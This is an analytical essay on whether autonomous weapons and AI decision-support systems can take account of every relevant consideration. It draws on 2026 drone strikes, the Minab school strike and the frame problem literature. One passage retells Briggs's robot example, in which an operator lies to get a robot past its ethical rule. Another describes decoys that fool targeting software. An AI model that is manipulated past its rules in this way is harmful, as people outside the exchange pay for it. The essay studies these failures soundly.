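# Whether autonomous systems can take account of everything relevant to a military decision

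## The claim and the terms it uses

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Critics object to such weapons on grounds that include human dignity, accountability and the danger of fast escalation. Another common objection is that too many things can matter to an attack for any designer to foresee them all, pay to specify them all or give a machine the means to detect them all. On this view, a machine will sometimes attack when something it could not take into account should have stopped it. Defenders of the weapons reply that human commanders also decide on partial information, often while tired and under fire.

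### One targeting decision

On 6 July 2026 a group of about six Russian Molniya drones, which are mass-produced fixed-wing aircraft, attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes how Ukrainian officials and drone experts think the drones worked. An operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, and as it drew near, software on board picked the object to hit, such as a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which draws on the same investigation, reports that before reaching the station, one drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed a 19-year-old accounting student and two men, aged 41 and 48.

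Suppose someone had to decide, in the last minute of that flight, whether to go on. It would matter whether the object in view really was a propane tank, whether it supplied an army or only local drivers, how many people stood nearby, and whether they would be gone in ten minutes. It would also matter whether a commander had called off the raid since launch, or whether friendly agents had moved into the street. The law on attacking a gas station in a city would be relevant, and the political consequences might be too. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, and a government might want to avoid that kind of attention. The height of the apartment building would matter as well, which an engineer would see at once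 but a lawyer might never consider.

A relevant consideration is anything that would change the right decision if the decision-maker knew it and weighed it. An input is a fact, estimate, rule or goal that the decision-maker actually uses. The objection concerns relevant considerations that never become inputs. But people are responsible for some of those omissions. Whoever programmed the Zaporizhzhia flight chose a gas station in a city, and almost certainly knew that civilians live there.

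International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, makes some of these considerations legal duties. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) names three. The duty of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking the target again or waiting.

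Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) contains a bolder reading, under which the law requires human judgment in assessing all three. If states accepted that reading, a machine attacking alone would break the law however much it took into account, so lawyers would not need the objection about information. States have not agreed on a dedicated rule of that kind. They have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular types of arms. In November 2026, its review conference gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument but left its legal nature open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

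### Two types of system and four routes into them

The definition of an autonomous weapon system given above follows a US Department of Defense directive. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars use similar definitions. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without an operator's help, regardless of how sophisticated it is or whether an operator can override it. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the definition refers only to human intervention.

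The UN expert group's draft wording is similar. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) requires that the system be able to "identify, select, and engage a target", and Lundgren and Wood report that the group's 2026 version adds that the engagement results in loss of life. They think the American and UN definitions are both too broad, and argue that the American one could cover a combat dog or even a human soldier.

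Landmines also qualify, and they are an extreme case. A simple pressure mine responds only to the weight on its plate, so a child can set it off as well as a soldier can. A narrower definition can leave no weapons to debate. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent and direction, which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Its 2022 doctrine softened that definition.

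A decision-support system is software that gathers information, ranks options or recommends a course of action, while a person formally makes the decision. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, date such systems to the 1970s, when developers wrote elaborate decision trees by hand. Machine learning has since shifted much of the work to training, in which a system picks up patterns from large amounts of data. The word "formally" covers both an officer who spends a day checking a recommended target and one who approves it after a glance.

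Every input to either type of system arrives by one of four routes: sensors, stored data, written rules and goals, or training. The Molniya, as the investigators describe it, used all four. Its sensor was a video camera. Its stored data were images of the terrain, which it could compare with the camera's view to stay on course. Someone had written in the course and the classes of object to attack. The software had learned to recognise a propane tank by training on examples.

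The same description shows how a consideration can fail to reach a system by any route. The drone had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so its operators could not send it anything they learned after launch. Training also leaves out some of what a system may encounter. Ukrainians in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, hoping that the tanks will no longer look like the ones the software was trained on.

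Decision-support systems draw on far more information. The American company Palantir says its MetaConstellation product combines feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and ships' identification signals with social media posts. It says trained models search this material for objects and meaning, and that users can write rules that trigger an alert. Wood and colleagues warn that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without checking it. They also cite Clearview AI as an example of large-scale stored data. The face-recognition firm offered its services to Ukraine and claims to hold ten billion images of faces.

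Software can also derive new inputs from old ones. A trained model might count the people in a camera image, and a written rule might then compare the count with a limit. But if no sensor, record, rule or training example bears on whether a commander has called off a raid, the software cannot work out the answer.

### The argument in six steps

The numbered argument below is a reconstruction, not a quotation from any one critic.

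1. What can matter to a combat decision has no fixed list.
2. A machine can weigh only what its sensors, stored data, written rules or training let it represent.
3. Designers cannot foresee every situation, and they cannot afford to provide for all the situations they do foresee.
4. So the machine will sometimes leave out something that matters.
5. A human in its place would have caught the omission often enough to make a difference.
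6. So militaries should not leave such decisions to machines.

*Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, cites an expert who works with these weapons and gives the example of a drone sent to fly 200 kilometres on its own. If a system error arises along the way, the drone may become a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He concludes that complete autonomy has serious limitations and that the operator will not disappear soon. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst in the same article, says the software compares camera images with examples uploaded earlier and steers accordingly, without understanding the situation as an operator does.

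Step 2 is close to true by definition, so the dispute there is over how much a machine can represent. A hand-written decision tree contained only what its developers had put into it. A model that learns from a large and varied body of data may represent things that no designer listed, and to that extent a designer's failure to foresee a situation (step 3) matters less. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and it may differ between a model trained to find propane tanks and one trained on most of the text on the internet.

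Step 4 follows from the earlier steps only if unforeseen situations that change the right decision arise in use often enough to be a concern. Designers may fail to foresee a situation that never arises, or one that arises but makes no difference to the right decision. The word "sometimes" does not specify a rate, so the premise would be true whether one attack in ten was bad or one in a million.

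The argument depends most on step 5. Without it, the argument would apply equally to people, who also lack a complete list of what matters and can weigh only what they have seen, read or learned. The claim therefore has to compare machines with people, and even then it does not quite establish the conclusion. In an invented example, a machine goes wrong in 20 of 1,000 attacks because it left something out, and a person in its place would have caught 10 of those omissions. If haste or fatigue would have led the same person into error in 15 attacks that the machine got right, putting the person in charge results in five more errors overall. Step 5 is true in this example, but step 6 still fails. To close the gap, a critic must add either that what people catch outweighs what they get wrong, or that some omissions are so grave that counting errors is the wrong measure.

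The Zaporizhzhia strike shows that this comparison can be hard even for a single case. A pilot watching the video might well have steered over the apartment building, but would presumably then have flown on to the gas station, since that was the task, and might have killed more people there. Noticing what the software missed would have made the flight more competent, but it would not have made the attack right.

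The conclusion also has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that militaries should never leave such decisions to machines. This follows only if the premises hold in every setting, including a warship's defence against incoming missiles on the open sea, where there may be few civilians to consider and too little time for a person to deliberate. The weak version allows delegation only in a stated place, for a limited time, and against a kind of target that is hard to confuse with anything else. Engineers call such a set of conditions an operational design domain. Within it, designers may have good reason to think that few things matter to the decision. Evidence of one omission that no designer could have prevented bears on the strong version only if a person would have done better in that situation. The weak version depends on whether anyone can define the conditions well and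 keep the weapon within them.

Campaigners often combine the two views. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross likewise asks states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to limit the rest. Both therefore accept delegating some decisions to attack objects to machines.

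### What militaries delegate in 2026

Militaries have delegated some decisions to autonomous systems for decades. Lundgren and Wood count missile-interception systems and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on enemy radar signals, as autonomous weapons under the standard definition. These systems rely on few inputs and mostly target objects, so defenders of the weak version find them easier to accept.

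In the Iran war, militaries have used AI at an earlier stage of targeting. According to Small Wars Journal, AI may help to detect, identify or rank targets under current American concepts of operation, while a human keeps authority over the final decision to engage, which makes the AI a form of decision support. Those concepts describe how the process is meant to run, and Anews observes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

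Most of the autonomy in the war in Ukraine is narrower than headlines suggest. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, a Ukrainian agency's account of reporting by Business Insider, explains target lock. A person marks a target for the drone's camera and guidance software, and the drone can then finish the attack even if jamming cuts the link. Because a person has selected the target, such a drone falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that every system on the battlefield still has a human in the loop to a considerable degree. Some cases are closer to meeting the definition. Ukraine says that in its Spiderweb operation of June 2025, drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned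 route, and that their warheads activated automatically on detecting targets.

A claim made public on 10 June 2026 describes far more autonomy than target lock. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that around mid-2024 a group of ten quadcopters had cut their communications link near Chasiv Yar, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), which relays the original report in New Scientist, reports that two Russian soldiers were killed and describes the mission as a one-off test with instructions to destroy everything the drones encountered. Such an instruction leaves very few relevant considerations. Whoever gave it had to assume that there were no civilians, surrendering soldiers or Ukrainian troops in the area.

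Kyiv had not confirmed the test by mid-August, and the claim comes from a drone manufacturer. Ukraine's rules forbid fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack, but Tom's Hardware reports that other officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies whether to relax them.

The evidence about the July strike is better, but it has gaps too. Ukrainian investigators infer that the drones were autonomous because they had cameras but no antennas for an operator, none of the group was transmitting, and each drone they examined contained a small Nvidia computer, a Jetson Orin. The computers were not encrypted, so experts could look at the terrain images and the code that specified target classes. Reporters from the Times saw the wreckage of two such drones and photographed the modules, which Nvidia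 identified as its own. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the Times article. A drone that isn't transmitting could also be flying to fixed coordinates. The camera and the code are the reasons to think this one was choosing an aim point, and in these accounts only the Ukrainian experts describe what the code contains.

Other reports make the inference more plausible. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) lists independent target selection among the behaviours observed in the V2U, an earlier Russian drone. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the Times that Ukraine had in recent months tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. No deaths from those tests are known. Firm confirmation of any of these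 attacks may take time, because a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator log or video feed to examine.

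## Relevance and the frame problem

The first two steps of the argument are that no fixed list covers everything that can matter to a combat decision, and that a machine can weigh only what it can represent. Philosophers and AI researchers have debated both points under the name of the frame problem, the problem of finding what is relevant to a decision without examining everything that is not. The two computer scientists who coined the term in the 1960s used it for a much narrower problem, which researchers have largely solved. A critic who cites the frame problem against autonomous weapons therefore has to mean the wider one.

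### What an action leaves unchanged

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to predict the results of actions by logical proof. In one example, a person looks up someone's telephone number and then calls them. To prove that the two people would end up in conversation, McCarthy and Hayes had to add the assumption that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Human readers take this for granted, but a proof can use only the assumptions its author has included. Each action needs one such statement for every property it does not change, so a program that handles 50 actions and 200 properties would need nearly 10,000 statements.

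The obvious remedy is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this default rule, because new facts can add conclusions but never remove them, and a conclusion drawn by default must be withdrawn when there is an exception. For example, moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Researchers later developed logics that let a program withdraw conclusions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, the technical problem is now "more-or-less solved".

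McCarthy and Hayes had also noticed a harder problem. The call might fail because someone had torn the page out of the directory or inked out the number, because the caller was blind, or because the other person had fallen ill. They could add a condition to exclude each of these, but they could always think of more. This is step 1 of the argument against autonomous weapons, applied to a phone call. They suggested that the program should conclude only that such a call *normally* succeeds, but warned that this might prove useless. Such a default rule lets a program go ahead unless it has evidence of trouble, but the program still needs a way to determine where to look for that evidence.

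### Three robots and a bomb

The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the wider problem in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with a story about three robots. Each robot's spare battery is in a room, on the same wagon as a time bomb.

The first robot, R1, pulls the wagon out of the room with both the battery and the bomb on it, and the bomb explodes. R1 already had the information that the bomb was on the wagon, but its program did not infer that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along, so better sensors would not have prevented the explosion.

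The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before carrying it out. It proves that pulling the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off as R1D1 is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels. These deductions are correct, but the program has no way to reach the one about the bomb first.

The designers' last robot, R2D1, has a method for tagging each implication as relevant or irrelevant, so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. R2D1 sits outside the room adding thousands of implications to its list of things to ignore, and the bomb goes off again. The tagging saves no time because the robot must examine each implication before dismissing it. Dennett quotes the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who argues that more rules don't help because a system that works by deduction will still produce all the unwanted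 conclusions, along with new ones about their irrelevance.

Dennett argues that knowing more about the world would not be enough for the robots. He imagines that R1D1 has perfect knowledge of probabilities. It assigns a probability of 0.7864 to the wheels making an audible noise, 0.999996 to there being no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 to the bomb staying on the wagon. It still has to find the one about the bomb among all the others before the bomb explodes. Similarly, a weapon with an excellent model of blast damage could still kill bystanders if its software did not consult the model when it mattered.

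Dennett argued that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows and work with a well-chosen part, without going through the rest to choose it. People manage this when they make a midnight snack, though they can't discover how through introspection. He concluded that the frame problem is everyone's problem, and that AI research deserves the credit for discovering it.

### Why a list of relevant facts runs out

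If a designer lists the relevant facts before a mission so that the system does not have to search for them, the list may well be incomplete, for a reason the philosopher Jerry Fodor gave in 1983. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, anything could turn out to be relevant to the consequences of an action, just as anything could turn out to bear on whether a scientific theory is true. Any belief may bear on any other if the right beliefs connect them. In 1987 Fodor called the frame problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

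Relevance also depends on what the decision-maker is trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard. The fact that it can now fill the cup matters if it is making tea, while the bare patch of shelf matters if it is cleaning the cupboard. A designer could list the relevant facts for each task, but the robot would still have to recognise which situation it is in, and for that it needs to know which features identify the situation. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, thought this led to an infinite regress, because those features are themselves relevant only in some broader situation.

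Why the height of the apartment building in Zaporizhzhia matters also depends on the purpose. Someone plotting a course to the gas station needs a route that clears the building, while someone estimating how many people the raid might kill can use the height as a clue to how many people live there.

Fodor's point is about what could matter, and it does not imply that unexpected facts often do. In chess the set of relevant facts is fixed and known in advance. A ship defending itself against missiles on the open sea is closer to that situation than a squad in a city is. So step 1 is true in principle everywhere, but a fact outside a sensible list of relevant facts is much more likely to change the right decision in some situations than in others. This supports the weak version of the argument, which allows delegation only under stated conditions, more than it supports the strong one.

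### A dilemma for weapons

*Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (Klincewicz, 2015) bases an argument about weapons on the philosophical frame problem. It responds to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", software that would block attacks forbidden by the laws of war.

He argues that to decide whether an attack is permissible, the software must judge its lethal consequences, and to do that it must first pick out the relevant ones. Unlike a chessboard, a battlefield has no defined set of possibilities. If the software examines all of them, it will sit idle like R1D1 while the fighting goes on. If it acts without examining them all, it will act rashly like R1 and may kill civilians or otherwise break the law. He writes that human soldiers at least know when to stop thinking. He concludes that the moral case for replacing soldiers with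 machines fails unless someone solves the frame problem, at least approximately.

Klincewicz adds what he calls the problem of representation, which arises before the frame problem. In one of Arkin's simulated missions, an uncrewed aircraft finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, an apartment building on another and a taxi on a third. The mission description already labels the convoy, the hospital and the taxi correctly. A real aircraft would have to derive those labels from camera images before it could apply its rules. Dennett's story leaves out the same step, since his robots never have to work out which object is the wagon.

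The roboticist Noel Sharkey argues in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that nobody has an adequate definition of a civilian that a programmer could translate into computer code. This objection applies to systems that need a written definition. A system trained on examples might sort people into civilians and fighters without one, though its error rate would be unknown until it was tested.

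A weakness of the dilemma is that Klincewicz counts any search that isn't exhaustive as rash. Soldiers also consider only some of the consequences before they act, and he offers no evidence about how well they choose which ones. Dennett notes that even very intelligent people overlook large and obvious flaws in their plans, and that they get by partly because they keep checking their progress. So the dilemma supports step 4, that a machine will sometimes miss something, but not step 5, about what a person would have caught.

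Stalling is also less harmful for some weapons than for others. The robots in the story cannot wait, because the bomb is ticking. A ground robot watching a road could hold its fire whenever it ran out of time to check, though it would lose the target. If a missile defence system waits, the crew may die. A fixed-wing drone over a city cannot wait for long either, because it cannot hover and will have to come down somewhere.

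Klincewicz accepts that future weapons might solve the problem approximately. His final objection is that the software needed to do this would be so complex that enemies could hack it.

### Robots among civilians

In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Gordon Briggs uses an imagined robot to show how even a single ethical rule can run into trouble. The robot is in a room with several towers of soda cans, and its rule is never to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone else. If the operator orders the robot to knock down the red tower, it refuses. But if the operator steers it in front of the tower and then orders it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because nobody gave it a rule connecting forward movement with falling cans. The programmer can add that rule, but another tower might hide the red one from view or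 topple onto it, and the programmer's task grows each time the robot gains a new ability, such as throwing things or repainting them.

The operator can also lie. In Briggs's example, the operator tells the robot that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is green, and the robot knocks it down. An improved robot relies on its own sensors over the operator's word, so the operator tells it that the owner has given him the tower. The next version rejects everything said by anyone who has given a forbidden order, which makes it useless to honest people who have forgotten which tower is whose. To distinguish them from liars, the robot would have to work out what each person believes and intends.

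Soldiers among civilians face the same task with much more at stake. Peacekeepers and counter-insurgency forces need to tell combatants from noncombatants by their intentions, a point Briggs takes from a 2012 chapter by Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello on the challenges of moving robots from noncivilian to civilian theatres. In a tank battle in an empty desert, a gunner may learn most of what he needs to know from the shape of a vehicle. In a town, a man digging beside a road might be burying a mine or mending a pipe, and almost anything could help show which, including the time of day, what he is carrying, whether the water was off that morning and whether the neighbours have left. Fodor's worry is therefore much more serious in the town than in the desert.

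Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, describes an invented case of this kind. An American lieutenant who has lost several men to snipers in Sana'a orders an autonomous weapon to accompany a squad and strike any sniper's nest it detects. The weapon was previously used in the Caucasus, where snipers often chose houses with certain features. It detects similar features in a nearby house and fires a rocket-propelled grenade, killing ten civilians. There are no snipers inside. Nobody had programmed the weapon to consider glare. Soldiers who had been fighting in the area would have known that the house was an unlikely nest, because glare from a nearby glass building made it hard to see on that side of the street when Americans usually patrolled.

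The glare is relevant only through a chain of inferences. It would make a patrol hard to see from the house, so a sniper would probably choose somewhere else, which means the people inside are probably civilians. A designer listing the signs of a sniper's nest probably wouldn't think to include the front of another building. The example illustrates Fodor's claim that a fact from anywhere may turn out to be relevant to a question.

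Scherer's example is weaker evidence that machines do worse than people. He credits the knowledge to soldiers who had fought in the area, and a squad newly arrived from the Caucasus might have made the same mistake. His weapon also differs from R1, which had the crucial fact and failed to use it, because nobody had given the weapon the fact or told its software to look for it. If a soldier had reported the glare and the weapon had stored the report, its software might still have been unable to connect sunlight with snipers.

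The lieutenant could also have saved the ten civilians with a simpler order, which allowed the weapon to fire only at a house from which someone had already shot at the squad. Nobody would then have needed to think of glare. But this order would give a real sniper the first shot, and a commander who has just lost several men may not accept that. Still, a cautious rule that requires strong evidence before an attack can sometimes protect people even when nobody has listed every relevant consideration.

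### Systems that do not work by deduction

R1D1 and R2D1 fail because they work through explicit statements one at a time, and AI researchers soon looked for ways to avoid that search. Minsky and Roger Schank proposed giving programs a stock of stereotyped situations, so that a program would attend to certain features and take the rest for granted. Such programs often behaved well when events matched the stereotype, but Dennett observed that they could otherwise behave as absurdly as an insect stuck in a fixed routine, and a designer had to patch them. Scherer's weapon learns from experience, but it goes wrong in a similar way when it applies a pattern from the Caucasus to Sana'a.

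Klincewicz allows that the frame problem might arise only for systems that apply rules of inference to symbols. A neural network instead passes signals through many connected units, and training sets the strength of the connections so that the network associates some inputs with others. In 2015 he called sophisticated programs of this type a promissory note. That judgement is now out of date, since software trained on examples can steer a cheap drone to a propane tank. Such software may still face the frame problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites philosophers who argue that the problem arises for neural networks too.

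Part of the disagreement is over definitions. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem as the difficulty of explaining how a non-magical system can think and act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in its context. This definition doesn't mention rules or symbols, so a system doesn't escape the problem just because it contains no rules. It still has to respond to the right things, which change with the context.

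Dreyfus applied this standard to Rodney Brooks's robots, which respond directly to their surroundings instead of reasoning from a detailed internal description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his verdict that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem", because they respond only to fixed features of the environment and not to changes in what those features mean.

The software on the Molniya drones, which by the investigators' account looked for a few classes of object, seems to fit that verdict. Its designers had avoided the frame problem by leaving almost everything out. The software could not get stuck on irrelevant deductions about the colour of the walls, because it did not represent walls, but it presumably could not take account of a queue of drivers next to the tank either. This is a cruder version of R1's mistake, since R1 at least had the bomb in its memory.

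Another reply is that people get relevance wrong too. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued in 1987 that people often fail to foresee consequences even when they have all the information they need, as novice chess players do. Fodor's answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, was that human limits do not explain how a mind separates what it considers from what it ignores. He was right if the aim is to explain thinking, but a military choosing between a soldier and a weapon doesn't need that explanation. Nobody has a full theory of how soldiers judge relevance, and armies rely on them anyway because they have long experience of how well soldiers do it. A weapon that judged relevance equally well would be as acceptable on this score, even if its designers couldn't explain how it worked, though they would need evidence that it performed that well.

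### What changes with language models

Training a language model adjusts a very large number of numerical values until the model predicts text well. Whatever the model learns about glass buildings or snipers is spread across those values, rather than stored in a list of facts that it has to check one by one. Given a soldier's report about the glass building, the model might connect the reflection with what a sniper can see, even though no designer had thought of glare or written a rule about it.

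A robot must also be able to tell which of its knowledge is relevant. Dennett remarks that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff unless it can find the right bits of knowledge at the right times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but that the hard part is working out that bananas and mandolins are relevant in the first place. An officer who searches thousands of intelligence reports has the same difficulty, because he won't search for "glare" unless he already suspects that it matters. A language model could suggest the search terms, but the result would then depend on how good its suggestions are.

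Language models are less prone to R1D1's kind of paralysis. They don't check their knowledge fact by fact, and training a model of a given size on more facts doesn't make it slower to produce the next word. But many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, and their developers or users have to decide how much of it to allow, so Hamlet's problem comes back in a milder form.

Dennett also describes a way to check for sensitivity to relevance. People judge whether someone is acting intelligently partly by asking what he would have done if the facts had been different, such as whether he would still have made the sandwich if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned. A tester could check a model the same way, by describing a suspected sniper's house, asking whether to attack it, then changing one detail and asking again. The model should be less likely to recommend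 an attack if the new detail is the glare, but its answer should stay the same if the new detail is the colour of the front door, unless people in that town paint the doors of clinics that colour.

With enough pairs of questions, the tester could estimate two error rates, which are how often the model disregards a detail that matters and how often it changes its answer because of one that doesn't. Suppose a model disregards 5 of every 100 details that should stop an attack, and calls off the attack for 30 of every 100 that shouldn't. A more cautious version might disregard only 2 but call off the attack for 60. R1, which is rash, and R1D1, which is paralysed, are then the two extremes of a scale, and Klincewicz's dilemma becomes a choice of where on the scale to operate. The right place depends on how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a lost target.

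For trained models, the wider frame problem has become a question of error rates. It remains unsolved in Fodor's sense, because a low error rate would not explain how a mind or a machine determines what is relevant. A low rate would still be evidence against the claim that machines cannot find the relevant facts at all. The philosophical arguments don't establish any particular model's error rate, or whether soldiers given the same descriptions would do better.

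In tests of this kind, testers can vary only the details that occur to them, a limitation that goes back to step 1. Someone who has never patrolled Scherer's street would not think to include the glare. Testers could draw on records of real attacks, since investigators sometimes find out what everyone had overlooked, but that works only for attacks that somebody investigated.

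## What information reaches the machine

Software that completely solved the frame problem could still attack the wrong building, because it can pick out relevant facts only from those it has. For example, if a database labels 1,000 buildings as military and 20 of the labels are wrong, a program that has only the labels and their error rate should estimate a 98 per cent chance that any one building is military. Further reasoning cannot improve that estimate. If 98 per cent is enough to justify an attack, the program will recommend attacking all 1,000 buildings, including the 20 that are wrongly labelled. To tell those 20 from the rest, it needs another input, such as a recent photograph.

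### Four ways a fact can go missing

Sensors cannot directly detect some facts, such as a person's intentions. A camera records what someone does, and an observer or a program has to infer what that person intends. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul destroyed a car and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* recounts that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, first called the strike self-defence against an imminent attack by the local branch of Islamic State. The apparent target, Zemari Ahmadi, was an engineer who had worked for a California-based food charity for 14 years. People made this mistake, so the difficulty is not unique to software.

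Legal status does not show up on camera either. A school can lose its legal protection while fighters use it as a base, so two buildings that look identical from the air may have different legal status. A wish to surrender is also invisible until someone acts on it. This case is a little easier because the law protects people who clearly express the wish, and a camera can at least detect raised hands or a white flag.

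A correct record can also go out of date. A mobile missile launcher may leave within the hour, while a barracks may stay for decades, and people may stop checking a record that has been right for that long.

People may know a fact and never enter it into the machine. In Scherer's story about the sniper's nest, soldiers who had fought in the area knew about the glare from the glass building, but nobody entered this information into the weapon's software. The soldiers may have had no access to the software, or may not have known that glare would affect the weapon.

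Finally, an enemy can falsify the information a machine receives. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy landing craft and fake radio traffic to convince German commanders that the main invasion would come near Calais. The plastic sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia is a cheap deception too. Accidental errors are more or less random, but an enemy who learns which input a weapon relies on will falsify that one. A low error rate in peacetime trials may therefore not last long in a war.

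### Failures that are certain but unpredictable

In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Holland Michel (2021) writes that an autonomous system can perform as its developers intend only if its data are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used to build and test it. A video that shows a man's car but not his intentions is incomplete, and an old label on a building may be inaccurate. Even a sharp, accurate image may be misaligned. Software that learned to recognise trucks in a desert, for example, may not recognise a truck under snow.

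Holland Michel argues that war makes all four requirements hard to meet because it is harsh, dynamic, complex and adversarial. Dust can cover a lens, a street can fill with people between two satellite passes, and an enemy can set out decoys. He concludes that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate, and he calls these failures "known unknowns".

Suppose that bad data spoil 1 mission in 200, and that these failures are independent of one another. Over 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.995^1000, which is more than 99 per cent, but nobody can tell in advance which missions will fail.

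A haulage company cannot predict when its lorries will have punctures, but it can carry spare tyres. Holland Michel's claim about autonomous systems is more worrying, because he thinks people cannot anticipate what form the failures will take either. In a UNIDIR press release (2021), he calls the systems' failure modes "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". If he is right, a commander cannot prepare for a particular failure as the haulage company does. A commander also cannot rely on a failure rate of 1 in 200 if conditions have changed since someone measured it.

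The press release also quotes him as saying that autonomous systems are unique in this respect, which goes too far. A human staff working from shared databases also needs complete, relevant and accurate data, and it can fail in ways that its members didn't expect. Two cases from 2026 involved such staffs using AI for decision support, but the kind of failure in both was already familiar.

### The school at Minab

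On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two other counts: Amnesty International's, of 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's, of at least 168 children and 14 teachers.

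The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has held back its report. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited people familiar with the matter who said top officials wanted to wait until after the elections at the earliest. The account of the investigation below therefore comes mostly from anonymous officials.

American target data classified the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. This had once been reasonable, since satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base inside a single compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school operated openly and had an official website. Reuters' *US may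 have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* cites archived copies of that website to show that the school was next to the Guard compound.

Some American analysts had noticed the changes. By 2019 one had logged remarks about the site, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. Two summaries of CNN's reporting differ on how the changes were discovered. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) attributes the discovery to a surveillance tool, while Straight Arrow News credits an analyst whose note the tool stored. In both accounts, the finding never reached the people choosing targets.

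The Pentagon's targeting systems flagged some of the Iranian records as outdated and in need of review. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders approved some of the strikes anyway, and two of them said that the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Much of the intelligence behind the first day's targets was more than ten years old. Aydogan reports that analysts had updated the records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not finished the fixed ones. That order made sense if they assumed that fixed sites change little, but at Minab the use of a building had changed.

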